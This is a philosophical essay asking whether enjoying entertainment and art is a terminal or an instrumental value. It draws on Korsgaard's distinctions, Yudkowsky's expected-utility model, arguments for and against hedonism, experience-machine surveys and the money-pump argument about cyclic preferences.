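# Entertainment and the enjoyment of art as terminal goals, and how to tell terminal from instrumental values

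## What it means to want something for its own sake

People spend a large part of their free time on films, series, music and novels, often with no further purpose. A *terminal value*, or terminal goal, is something an agent values for its own sake. The stock example is happiness. An *instrumental value*, such as money, is something an agent values because of what the agent expects it to bring about. It is less obvious whether an evening's entertainment is a terminal or an instrumental value. People who write about decision theory and artificial intelligence usually say "terminal", while most philosophers say "final value" or "end".

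A person spends an evening watching a series, and the next day a colleague asks her why. She might answer that she was tired and it relaxes her, or that everyone in the office is watching it and she wants to join the conversation. She might also say that she likes it, and not know what to add when he asks what liking it is for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) presents an argument that questions of this kind have to stop somewhere. Suppose relaxing is good because it helps her sleep, and sleep is good because it keeps her well. If each thing is good only because of the next, the chain has to end in something that is good in itself. This gives some reason to think that she has terminal values, but no reason to think that watching the series is one of them, since the chain might pass through the series and end at her health.

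### Valuing a thing and its being worth valuing

The colleague can learn from her answers what she values, but not whether the series was worth an evening, because people can overvalue or undervalue things. Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives several examples. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers and valued it. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is only good for what it buys. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although it has no value, and a philistine who owns a Picasso wants it only to impress his friends. The definitions of terminal and instrumental value given above concern what people value, so money is a terminal value for the miser, however foolish he is to have it.

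Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, rejects the view that whatever a person values as an end is thereby good as an end. He uses an old argument that he finds in Franz Brentano. Some people love what others hate, so if love made a thing good as an end and hatred made it bad as an end, a series with devoted fans and equally devoted detractors would be both at once. The natural reply is that the series is good for the fans and bad for the detractors, but being good *for* someone is different from being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a villain whose health is good for him, though one may still deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. An evening in front of the television could likewise be good for the viewer without making the world any better.

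### Korsgaard's two distinctions

The word "intrinsic" is confusing here because many writers use it as the opposite of "instrumental". In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that this usage treats two separate contrasts as one. The contrast between ends and means is about whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness is about where the thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its value because of its internal properties alone, while an extrinsically good thing gets its value from some other source.

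Her example of an end whose goodness is extrinsic is happiness, as Kant understood it. Everyone wants happiness as an end, but Kant held that it is good only when accompanied by a good will, so its goodness depends on a condition outside it.

For entertainment a good deal hangs on this. Suppose a series is good only because people enjoy it. Its goodness depends on something outside it, so it is extrinsically good. Anyone who takes "extrinsic" to mean "instrumental" will now conclude that the series is a device for producing pleasure, in the way that an aspirin is a device for stopping pain. Korsgaard names this as one of the bad results of the confusion: things whose goodness depends on their pleasantness come to look like mere means to pleasure. Once the two contrasts are apart the conclusion no longer follows. The series may depend on the viewer's interest for its goodness and still be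 something she wants as an end. (It may also be a mere means after all. Korsgaard's point removes a bad argument for that view and leaves the view itself standing.)

Korsgaard's two distinctions need some revision. A commenter on Michael Pakaluk's blog post *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007) pointed out that she defines one by how we value things and the other by what has value. Pakaluk concluded that they are hardly two distinctions within the same subject. Langton proposes applying each distinction to both how things have value and how people value them. A thing can have value intrinsically or extrinsically, and people can value it in either way. Instrumental value is then the kind of extrinsic value that comes from a thing's effects.

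She made the change because of cases like that of a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He values the ring neither for its own sake nor for anything it does. Plenty of viewing is like this. A woman who watches an old comedy every Christmas because her father loved it watches it for the sake of something else, but she isn't using the comedy as a means of getting that thing.

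Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) raise a more serious objection in *A Distinction in Value*. They think Korsgaard's talk of a "source" of value conflates the features that make an object good with whatever makes those features count. In chess, a move is legal because of the position on the board, but such positions make moves legal only by human convention. Similarly, the viewer's liking for the series may give it value, but she likes it for its dialogue and plot, which are internal to it. In that case its value is still intrinsic in the sense that matters, and Korsgaard has not yet given an example of an end whose goodness depends on anything external. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen believe such ends exist, but they think the examples have to be things people value for their own sake because of their relations to other things.

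### The coat, the pen and the dress

Tucker collects three examples that have become standard. Korsgaard's is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it among their life's ambitions next to travel or peace of mind, so they do not want it only as a means. Yet nobody would care about coats if humans did not feel the cold, which makes it absurd to say that the coat is good in itself, apart from all conditions. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has long since served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value it for its own sake, and that the world would be poorer without it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Admirers may want it in order to feel connected to her, which would make it a means, but Rabinowicz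 and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that people who idolise Diana do not simply find the dress useful.

Tucker argues that none of these things can be valuable as an end. He works from what his opponents themselves mean by the phrase. On one of their accounts, a thing is valuable as an end only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. Now take the pen:

1. If the pen is valuable as an end, this is because it was instrumentally valuable. (Kagan accepts this himself.)
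2. If it was instrumentally valuable, this is because something else is valuable, namely the good that the signing did.
3. So if the pen is valuable as an end, this is because something else is valuable.

The step to (3) relies on "because of" being transitive. But (3) contradicts the account, so the pen is not valuable as an end. The same argument applies to the coat, since part of its value comes from keeping out the cold. The dress's defenders say only that it is valuable because it was Diana's, so Tucker has to start his argument differently. He asks us to imagine that Diana had been a villain. The dress would then lose its appeal, so its value must depend on the value of her life and actions.

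Tucker makes the same argument against two other accounts that his opponents give. Some say that a thing is valuable as an end only if it is fitting to care about it for its own sake. Others say it must add to the world's value directly, not through something else. Tucker argues that it is fitting to care about the pen only because it is fitting to care about what the pen helped to do, and that the pen adds to the world's value only through what it helped to do.

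Tucker argues that almost everything would meet the requirement if a defender relaxed it to ask only that a thing's value not depend *entirely* on the value of something else. A knife's usefulness depends partly on the shape of the blade, so even that usefulness would count as underived value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes, without endorsing, another way out of the argument. A thing might be good in its own right *because* it is a means to something, whatever that something is worth. This would block step (2), but I doubt it helps with Lincoln's pen, because a pen used to sign a thousand laundry lists was just as much a means and nobody wants to keep that pen in a museum.

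Tucker thinks his opponents go wrong by assuming that anything with more than instrumental value must be valuable as an end. A good test result, for example, is a sign of health, but it neither causes health nor counts as an end. The coat, the pen and the dress have what he calls sentimental value, because they stir the feelings of particular people and are valuable for those people.

Tucker admits that the argument does not obviously apply to every case in the literature, such as a forest that is valuable because no human has touched it. The diagnosis also relies on the premise that to be valuable as an end is to be valuable impartially, from nobody's point of view in particular. Tucker calls this premise uncontroversial, but it seems to conflict with the view Korsgaard (2025) now defends in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, that everything good must be good for someone.

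Even if Tucker is right, the viewer can still have the evening's enjoyment of her series as a terminal value. His argument is about what is valuable, and he grants that people value the dress as more than a means. Enjoyment is also more plausibly worth valuing as an end than the pen is, since its worth does not obviously come from some other good that it once served.

### Parts of an end, and mixed motives

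The viewer pays for a subscription and switches on the television in order to enjoy the series. These are ordinary means, which come before the enjoyment and help to cause it. She also watches the episode in order to enjoy it, but watching is part of enjoying it rather than a step that comes before. A *constitutive means* is something done for the sake of an end that it is part of. Hearing a song in order to enjoy it is another example.

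Watching an episode is part of enjoying it, though it is easy to mistake the watching for a means to the enjoyment. The viewer's subscription is a means, and if a cheaper one offered the same programme, she could switch and lose nothing she cared about. If she replaced the episode with something else equally pleasant, she would have a different enjoyment. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the relation of part to whole as a possible case of something that is good because of something else without being a means to it. It also describes a related idea, "inherent value", which is the kind of value a painting has because appreciating it would be good. The painting is the object of the appreciation, so it would be odd to class it as a means, like the bus that took the visitor to the gallery.

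Philosophers disagree about how a thing's parts affect whether it is valuable for its own sake. Tucker would make an exception to his rule about derived value, so that a whole can be valuable as an end because its parts are valuable. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, G. E. Moore was stricter in his *Ethics*, where he held that a thing is good for its own sake only if none of its parts is bad or indifferent. By that standard, a pleasant evening that includes a dull subplot is good for the sake of the pleasure in it, not for its own sake. Most later writers have not followed Moore, and very little that anyone does would meet his standard. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) draws a separate distinction among things we value non-instrumentally, between those we ultimately care about and those that contribute value to something larger. A viewer might ultimately care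 about this evening, or about a life with such evenings in it.

The viewer doesn't have to choose between her answers to the colleague. Langton sees nothing to rule out a person's valuing one thing in several ways at once, so the viewer can watch both because she wants to know how the story ends and because it relaxes her. Finding a use for an activity is therefore not enough to show that the use is why the person does it.

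### A decision model

Mixed motives are hard to separate in ordinary language because "I want" covers both ends and means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, tries to separate them with a little mathematics, after first defining the terms in words. Instrumental values are desirable only because of their expected consequences, while terminal values are desirable without that condition. For example, I want to give my sister penicillin because I expect it to cure her pneumonia, but my wanting her to live doesn't depend on what I expect to follow from it.

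The definition fails as it stands. If saving my sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, I would not give her the penicillin. My wish to save her therefore does depend, in a way, on consequences, so the definition, taken literally, wrongly implies that her life was never a terminal value of mine.

Yudkowsky's replacement has four components:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or she dies
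- a list of actions: give penicillin, or withhold it
- a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1, and without it she lives with probability 0.3 and dies with probability 0.7

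The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability given that action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

- Give penicillin: (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9
- Withhold penicillin: (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3

So the agent gives the penicillin. Terminal values are part of the utility function, and the black hole is no longer a puzzle, because an outcome in this model is a whole course of events. "She recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is one outcome, with a very low utility. Her recovery still counts in its favour, but the loss of the Earth counts against it by far more.

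At this stage there are no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes and penicillin has no number of its own. Instrumental values appear once we fill in the causal steps. In Yudkowsky's example, someone going to buy chocolate picks up the keys, gets into the car and drives to the supermarket. If being in the car reliably leads to being at the shop, however one got into the car, then a planner can save effort by aiming at being in the car and working out the rest separately. Being in the car then has instrumental value, but only as a shortcut in the calculation, which a sensible planner drops when the regularity fails. Such a planner wouldn't get into the car by ripping the door off with a steam shovel, and would put the keys back if the radio reported that an earthquake had destroyed the shop's chocolate.

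Instrumental values therefore depend on beliefs. If the agent comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that withholding it cures the disease, the two sets of probabilities swap. Giving penicillin now scores 0.3 and withholding it scores 0.9, so the agent's choice reverses even though its utility function has not changed.

The viewer's evening fits the same scheme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she assigns 1 to being rested tomorrow and 0.5 to enjoying the story, and that the two values add. She can watch the series, which she is sure to enjoy and which leaves her rested with probability 0.7, or take a walk, which she does not enjoy but which leaves her rested with probability 0.9. Watching scores 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and the walk scores 0.9, so she watches. If she cared only about rest, the scores would be 0.7 and 0.9, and she would walk. Now she learns that cliffhangers keep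 her awake, and her chance of being rested after an episode drops to 0.3. Watching now scores 0.8, so she takes the walk. Enjoying the story is still worth 0.5 to her, so it remains a terminal value and does not become instrumental when other considerations outweigh it.

The model also helps answer a familiar cynical argument. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother cares only about her own happiness and helps her son for the sake of it. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must still have felt that choice to be the most important. Yudkowsky objects that this reply switches from utility to expected utility. Utility belongs to outcomes, and the original claim was that the mother assigns it only to her own states of mind. The reply is about the expected utility of her action, and every agent in the model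 takes the action with the highest expected utility, whatever it cares about. Similarly, "she watched because that was what she most wanted to do" is true of the viewer whatever her motives, so it does not show that she was after a pleasant state of mind and had no interest in the story.

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes terminal value as something one can usually assess at a single event, whatever happens later, whereas instrumental value depends on the event's expected future. If someone adding up values credits the keys, the drive and the shop with the value of the chocolate, and then adds the chocolate itself, they count one treat four times. Watching is a constitutive means to enjoyment. An arrow in a causal diagram would show it happening before the enjoyment and producing it, but watching is part of the enjoyment, so it is better to describe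 both as a single outcome.

All this is simple because the utility function is written down in advance, but people have no such list to consult. Yudkowsky suspects that the brain does not firmly separate beliefs about ends from beliefs about means, and that it probably does not store the history of how its values arose. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to other ends, such as saving lives. He thinks that asking "would you do X if Y?" often helps to trace a value to its origin, but he warns that misleading dilemmas are common and that the work is prone to error. The viewer who tells her colleague that she just likes the series may be right, or she may have missed a further reason for watching it.

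## What is wanted in entertainment and art

Suppose the viewer is right that she watches the series only because she likes it. It is still unclear what she wants for its own sake. She might want the pleasure, the activity of attending to the episode, the series itself, or the experience she has when a scene strikes her as good. She usually gets all of these together, so it helps to imagine people who get only one.

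- Someone swallows a pill and for forty minutes feels exactly as pleased as an episode would have made her, with the television off. She gets the pleasure.
- A reviewer sits through a comedy he finds feeble, following every line because he has to write about it. He gets the activity of attending. (There is a work in front of him, since nobody can attend to nothing, but it is not one he would want for itself.)
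- A woman leaves money in her will to preserve a silent film that she has never seen. If the archive does its job, she gets the work itself.
- A composer dreams that he is listening to a rival's symphony. It seems magnificent to him and makes him miserable, and on waking he realises that no such symphony exists. He gets the experience of a work as good.

The reviewer would rather be somewhere else, and the composer would rather have slept without dreaming, so neither attending nor a sense of the work's goodness seems worth much to them on its own. The silent film is a harder case. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky says he would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, just as he would not value ice cream apart from someone eating it. The woman who left the money may disagree, though she probably hoped somebody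 would watch the film.

Yudkowsky concludes that, for him, full value requires both something in the world and somebody's experience of it. On that view, the viewer wants to enjoy *this series*, a terminal goal that includes the pleasure, her attention to the series, and the series itself. A hedonist thinks the viewer wants only the pleasure.

### How entertainment differs from art

People might want different things from a quiz show and a string quartet. In section 44 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished agreeable arts, which aim only at enjoyment, from fine art. His examples of agreeable arts include amusing stories and jokes told at dinner, and the music that keeps the guests cheerful while nobody listens to how it is put together. Fine art also gives pleasure, but from reflecting on what the work presents and not from sensation alone. Kant's dinner music is close to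 a real case of wanting the pleasure of music without attending to it.

R. G. Collingwood, in *The Principles of Art* (1938), separated amusement art from what he called art proper. An amusement rouses an emotion so that the audience can enjoy it in a make-believe situation, without carrying it over into practical life. A thriller frightens its readers, but the fear ends when they close the book. The thriller writer knows beforehand which emotion he wants to produce and chooses the means, as a craftsman would. An artist proper has no such plan, because he finds out what he feels only by expressing it. So for Collingwood an amusement is only a means to an emotion, which its audience values for its own sake. This is roughly the hedonist's view, restricted to entertainment.

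*Against Modernism and Postmodernism on Art and Entertainment* (Hamilton, 2023) offers definitions that are adequate here. *Entertainment* is meant to please an audience by amusing, exciting or otherwise diverting them, and it requires little concentrated effort. *Art* is a skilled practice with a conscious aesthetic aim, and it richly rewards aesthetic attention. Hamilton also distinguishes art, which merits attention, from successful entertainment, which merely gets it.

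The definition of entertainment concerns what the entertainer aims at, and the audience may want something else, so hedonism does not follow from the definition. A comedian wants people to laugh, but the people laughing are thinking about the joke. Collingwood's thriller writer may treat his plot as a device for producing fear, while his readers want to know whether the heroine escapes.

Hamilton reports that Richard Shusterman sees art and entertainment as allied categories with no sharp line between them, so that one thing can belong to both. What counts as entertainment also depends on what people contrast it with. They once contrasted it with philosophy and the serious business of life, and the fine arts then counted as entertainment. In *Divertissement et art populaire*, Shusterman describes critics who admit to liking popular films and music, but only as entertainment. He suspects that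 the opposition between high and popular art rests on the more basic contrast between art and entertainment.

Hamilton agrees with much of this and gives good examples. Dickens and Shakespeare set out to entertain. When Duke Ellington visited Europe in the 1930s, he was surprised that authorities there regarded him as a real composer. Audiences in the 1790s reportedly thought of *The Magic Flute* as entertainment, and it is now high art. But Hamilton still thinks art and entertainment are distinct. In his view, Bach's *St Matthew Passion* gives pleasure but could entertain only if performed amusingly badly. He places Theodor Adorno at the other extreme, for holding that anyone who "concretely enjoys artworks" is a philistine.

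If Shusterman and Hamilton are right, the label on a work is a poor guide to what a particular person wants from it. One person watches *The Big Sleep* for the jokes and another for Howard Hawks's direction. Westphal (2010), in *What's the difference between aesthetic and entertainment value?*, suggests that entertainment value is diversion and aesthetic value is engagement. This distinction applies better to ways of watching than to films.

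The word "passive" also describes the audience, who need to be attentive but don't need much effort or skill. Hamilton observes that it would be odd for someone to say they had to work hard to enjoy the entertainment, though he allows exceptions. One is *The Big Sleep*, whose plot is so tangled that Raymond Chandler, who wrote the novel, could not tell Hawks who had killed the chauffeur.

Passive entertainment offers less to want besides pleasure than active pursuits do. A chess player can want to win, and a novelist can want to have written a good book, but someone watching a series achieves nothing by it. Passive entertainment is therefore the strongest case for hedonism, and counterexamples from science or friendship may not apply to it.

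### The claim that only the pleasure matters

The hedonist's argument about the viewer runs as follows:

1. She expects to get pleasure from the series.
2. If she stopped expecting pleasure from it, she would stop watching.
3. If someone would give up a thing on ceasing to expect pleasure from it, then she wants the thing only as a means to the pleasure.
4. So she wants the series only as a means to the pleasure.

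Few people would deny (1). (2) has exceptions, such as the person who finishes a harrowing documentary out of duty, but it is true of most people who watch for no further purpose. The problem is with (3). The viewer would also stop watching if the room filled with smoke, yet she does not watch for the sake of clean air. Pleasure is closer to her motive than clean air is, but the fact that she would stop without it does not show that it is all she wants.

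Yudkowsky, who credits the point to a paper by Sober and Wilson, says that for all our values to reduce to happiness, happiness must be the *only* consequence that counts in every decision. It is not enough for happiness to be involved in most of our decisions, or even to be the most important consequence in all of them. Someone who takes a painkiller while writing a blog post wants to be rid of the headache, but may also want to get on with the post.

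In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper distinguishes how an end is connected to happiness from what a person intends in pursuing it. An end is *structurally constitutive* of happiness if it always occurs together with happiness and helps to make it up. Piper suggests that experiencing a work of art may be like this, whereas having a well-paid job may not. An end is *intentionally instrumental* to happiness if someone pursues it only because she believes that it results in happiness. One end can be both. A woman might always be happy when she hears a certain quartet, and her happiness might consist partly in hearing it, yet she might go to the concert only for the happiness. The hedonist and his opponent disagree about what the listener is pursuing, so the hedonist cannot prove his case by showing that enjoyment always comes with pleasure, and his opponent cannot refute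 it by showing that the listening is part of the enjoyment.

Piper also quotes the best argument that what the viewer wants must be pleasure. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reported that when he considered a feeling apart from its causes and effects, he could find nothing preferable in it except its pleasantness. That may be right about feelings, but it leaves out the series that causes the feeling, so it does not settle whether the viewer also wants the series.

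### Butler's reply

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic answer to hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that the pleasure of getting something presupposes that one wanted it. Without an appetite for food, eating would please us no more than swallowing a stone. In steps:

1. The pleasure of satisfying a desire depends on already having the desire.
2. So that desire is not itself a desire for that pleasure. It is a desire for something else, such as food.
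3. So people want some things other than pleasure.

A reader who reaches the last chapter of a detective novel wants to know who committed the crime, so she is pleased to find out. Someone who starts the book at the last chapter learns the same fact but feels little.

The first of two replies to Butler's argument is that some pleasures depend on no earlier desire. A tune from a passing car can please someone who was not hoping for music, and much light entertainment may please in the same way. This doesn't refute Butler's conclusion, which requires only that some desires be for things other than pleasure, but it means his argument applies to less of an evening's viewing.

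The second reply is more damaging. A hedonist can grant that the reader wants to know who did it and say that she wants this as a means. She has learned that curiosity followed by an answer is delightful, so she buys a book that will make her curious. Before she bought it she had never heard of the victim and did not care who killed him. Butler can explain why the ending pleases her, but his argument does not explain why she opened the book. He shows that not every desire has pleasure as its object, which leaves open the possibility that she acquires the other desires for the pleasure of satisfying them. (Aiming at pleasure may also be a poor way to get it. That is the paradox of hedonism, and it concerns whether enjoyment can be a coherent end.)

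### The pill that gives the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky distinguishes wanting scientific discovery from wanting the pleasure it gives by describing a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had argued that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery by simulating it. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would never voluntarily take one. Stock replied that the pills would be so much fun that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said it was why he would make sure never to take them.

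Yudkowsky expects more pleasure from the pill but refuses it, which is a counterexample to the claim that he wants only the pleasure of discovery. He would also refuse to enter a "holodeck", a simulated world in which one might fall in love with someone who has no mind, even if he could take a second pill to forget that he had entered it. Since he would refuse even then, he is not only avoiding the unhappiness of knowing.

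One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that the pill would work, since a person's mind would keep looking for the accomplishment and find nothing there. A hedonist can add that the pleasure of discovery, or of following a good story, is a distinct kind that no pill would supply. John Stuart Mill similarly distinguished higher from lower pleasures and claimed that people who know both prefer the higher. Daniel Little, in *Entertainment as a valuable thing*, thinks that the television audience largely refutes Mill, since it includes plenty of professors and literary critics who know both kinds and go on enjoying both.

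Even if Mill was right, the reply creates a problem for the hedonist. If the viewer wants only this pleasure, and only this series can give it, then nothing else can replace the series as a means to it. The hedonist can still insist that she wants the series only for the pleasure, but he has to mention the series to describe that pleasure. It is then hard to say how his view differs from the view that she wants to enjoy the series.

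Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had stopped asking why. If one person values discovery and another does not, this reader argued, the natural explanation is that valuing it makes the first person happy. A more careful version of this objection is that Yudkowsky refuses the pill because the thought of taking it displeases him *now*.

Yudkowsky argues in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that the cynic about the mother and the truck confuses the utility of outcomes with the expected utility of actions, and both versions are open to the same objection. He adds that the mother has to imagine her son alive in order to save him. Imagining is a state of her mind, but she imagines her son and not that state, so his survival is her goal. Similarly, when a viewer looks forward to a finale, the thought is pleasant, but it is about the finale and not about pleasure.

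The charge works only against a hedonist who changes the subject. One who sticks to outcomes can say that the viewer's utility function covers only her own states of mind. This implies that she should be indifferent between any two futures in which her states of mind are the same. Suppose she can see either the real finale or a stranger's forgery, which she would enjoy just as much and never detect. If she prefers the real one, she wants something besides pleasure, but if she has no preference, the hedonist may be right about her.

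### The experience machine

In the best-known example of this kind, *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a person spending her whole life in a tank, attached to a machine that stimulated her brain. She would seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, and would believe it was really happening. She would choose her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to the question of what someone who has long been in the tank is like. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

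Nozick's first reason is close to Butler's argument. He says we want the experience of doing some things only because we first want to do them. In a 1989 version, he adds the example of an artist whose critics and friends praise his work but snicker behind his back. The artist takes pleasure in his success because he thinks it is real, and he wants it to be real, not merely to think it is.

Philosophers have used the machine against two easily confused theories. *Psychological hedonism* is the theory that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake, and the claim about the viewer is an instance of it. *Hedonism about well-being* is the theory that only pleasure is good in itself for a person. Someone could want contact with reality and wrongly believe that it is good for her. Most of the surveys are about well-being, but several are also relevant to what people want.

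In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) chose reality. But many gave reasons that Nozick had asked readers to set aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused seemed not to accept the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people.

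Felipe de Brigard's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) reversed Nozick's choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told one group of 24 students that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. He told another group that they were really millionaires in Monaco, and half preferred to stay. He attributed the results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, and argued that the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's offer.

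The prison result is weak evidence for this, because someone can care a great deal about reality and still not want to spend it in prison. (The Internet Encyclopedia presents the 13 per cent who chose reality as the result for the reversed machine in general, but the figure comes from the prison version.) The Monaco result is better evidence, because if people cared only about being in touch with reality and had no bias, nearly all of them should have left for Monaco.

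Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences took place there. When asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5 per cent of participants chose the machine. Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that this does not show they were hedonists, since they may have thought that reality matters but that a lot of extra pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box, or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

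| Scenario | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer, for oneself | 79 students (Weijers) | 16% |
| Already in the machine; real life is in prison | 24 students (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already in the machine; real life is in Monaco | 24 students (De Brigard) | 50% |
| A stranger, half in and half out; machine more pleasant | 77 students (Weijers) | 54.5% |
| A stranger, half in and half out; equally pleasant | 81 people online (Rowland) | 10% |

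(Rowland gives 82 as the number of students for Weijers's stranger, but 54.5 per cent is 42 out of 77 and does not match any whole number out of 82.)

Hedonists have several answers to Rowland. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was a serious mistake not to let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland had anticipated this and asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments interfere when people compare such lives, since a real life does some good to others. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) question another argument of this type, which compares two lives that feel exactly alike. They object that nobody should be entirely certain of hedonism. If there is even a small chance that reality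 is worth something, a sensible hedonist will also choose the real life when it is just as pleasant.

That last answer is a good one, and it means that Rowland's result does not show that 90 per cent of people reject hedonism. But it works only for choices between equally pleasant lives. Most of Weijers's students turned down the more pleasant life when he gave them Nozick's offer. Someone who does that is giving up pleasure for reality, or at least to keep the life they already have.

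Philosophers do not seem to judge these cases much better than lay people. Earlier studies had found lay people who refused the machine for themselves but recommended it to a stranger, so *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) tested whether philosophers did better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, they were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers misread the scenario or added details to it, compared with 39 per cent of the lay people.

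People who refuse a more pleasant life out of attachment to the one they have are still not choosing the most pleasant option. Status quo bias therefore removes a reason to think that they value reality, but it gives no reason to think that they want only pleasure, as psychological hedonism claims. Matthew Silverstein defended that claim in 2000 by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this relies on unconscious desires for which there is no independent evidence. Even if Silverstein is right about where our desires come from, people may now want something other than pleasure.

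### One evening in the machine

The surveys are about whole lives or years of life, and people's preferences about those may not extend to an evening's entertainment. Nozick had no objection to the experience machine's pleasures "in limited doses". Many of the reasons for refusing the machine also hardly apply to watching television. The viewer already knows that the characters in her series do not exist, she accomplishes nothing by watching them, and nobody depends on her for the next hour.

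In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a choice closer to the ones people face on an ordinary evening. When they offered people a pill instead of the machine, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world, so she could take it and still watch the series. Accepting it shows that people will take extra pleasure when they can keep the rest of their lives, but not that they would give up the series for it.

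To find out what a viewer wants from tonight's episode of a series, one could offer her two machines. The first produces in her every sight and sound of the episode, in order. She would lose the sofa and the screen, but it is hard to see what else she would lose, and she could still discuss the plot with her colleagues the next day. The second produces only the contentment that the episode would have left her with. If she would happily use the first and has no interest in the second, she wants to follow the story and enjoy it, not just to feel content afterwards. If she would be equally happy with either, the hedonist is right that she wants the contentment. Many people would surely take either on some evenings.

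## Whether enjoyment can be a coherent end

Whether a viewer wants to follow a story and enjoy it, or only to feel content for an hour, she seems to have a terminal value. A critic could still say that enjoyment is an incoherent thing to pursue for its own sake. The charge is hard to answer because "incoherent" can mean at least four things:

- her preferences contradict one another
- her preferences change from one night to the next, so she has no settled end
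- pursuing enjoyment stops her from getting it
- wanting enjoyment, with nothing further in view, makes no sense

An end can have one of these faults without another. Someone whose only aim is to count blades of grass may have perfectly consistent preferences and achieve his aim every day, but his neighbours will still wonder why he values counting grass.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose the viewer prefers a film to a book, a book to a walk, and a walk to a film. Each preference is ordinary, but together they are *cyclic*. Suppose also that she would always pay £1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. She starts the evening with the film planned and £20 in her purse.

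1. She would rather walk than see the film, so she pays £1 to swap. She now has the walk and £19.
2. She would rather read than walk, so she pays another £1. She now has the book and £18.
3. She would rather see the film than read, so she pays again. She now has the film and £17.

She has the film she started with and £3 less, although every swap gave her something she preferred. Six rounds would leave her with £2. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*.

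If someone prefers a film to a book, the book to a walk, and the walk to the film, no utility function can represent their preferences. A utility function gives a higher number to whichever option the person prefers, so the film's number would have to be higher than itself.

A real person would notice what was happening and refuse to trade. That would save her money, but she still could not say how best to spend the evening, because whatever she picked, she would prefer something else.

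She can become consistent by giving up any one of the three preferences, so the film is not to blame for the inconsistency. If she stops preferring the walk to the film, her ranking is film, book, walk. If she stops preferring the film to the book, it is book, walk, film. If she stops preferring the book to the walk, it is walk, film, book. The film can therefore come first, last or in the middle, and consistency alone gives no reason to choose one of these rankings over the others.

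The standard axioms of expected utility theory, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, are similar in this respect. They apply to preferences among options, including gambles:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
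- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Someone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The axioms constrain only how preferences fit together, whatever A, B and C are, so it is hard to see how they could rule out any single end.

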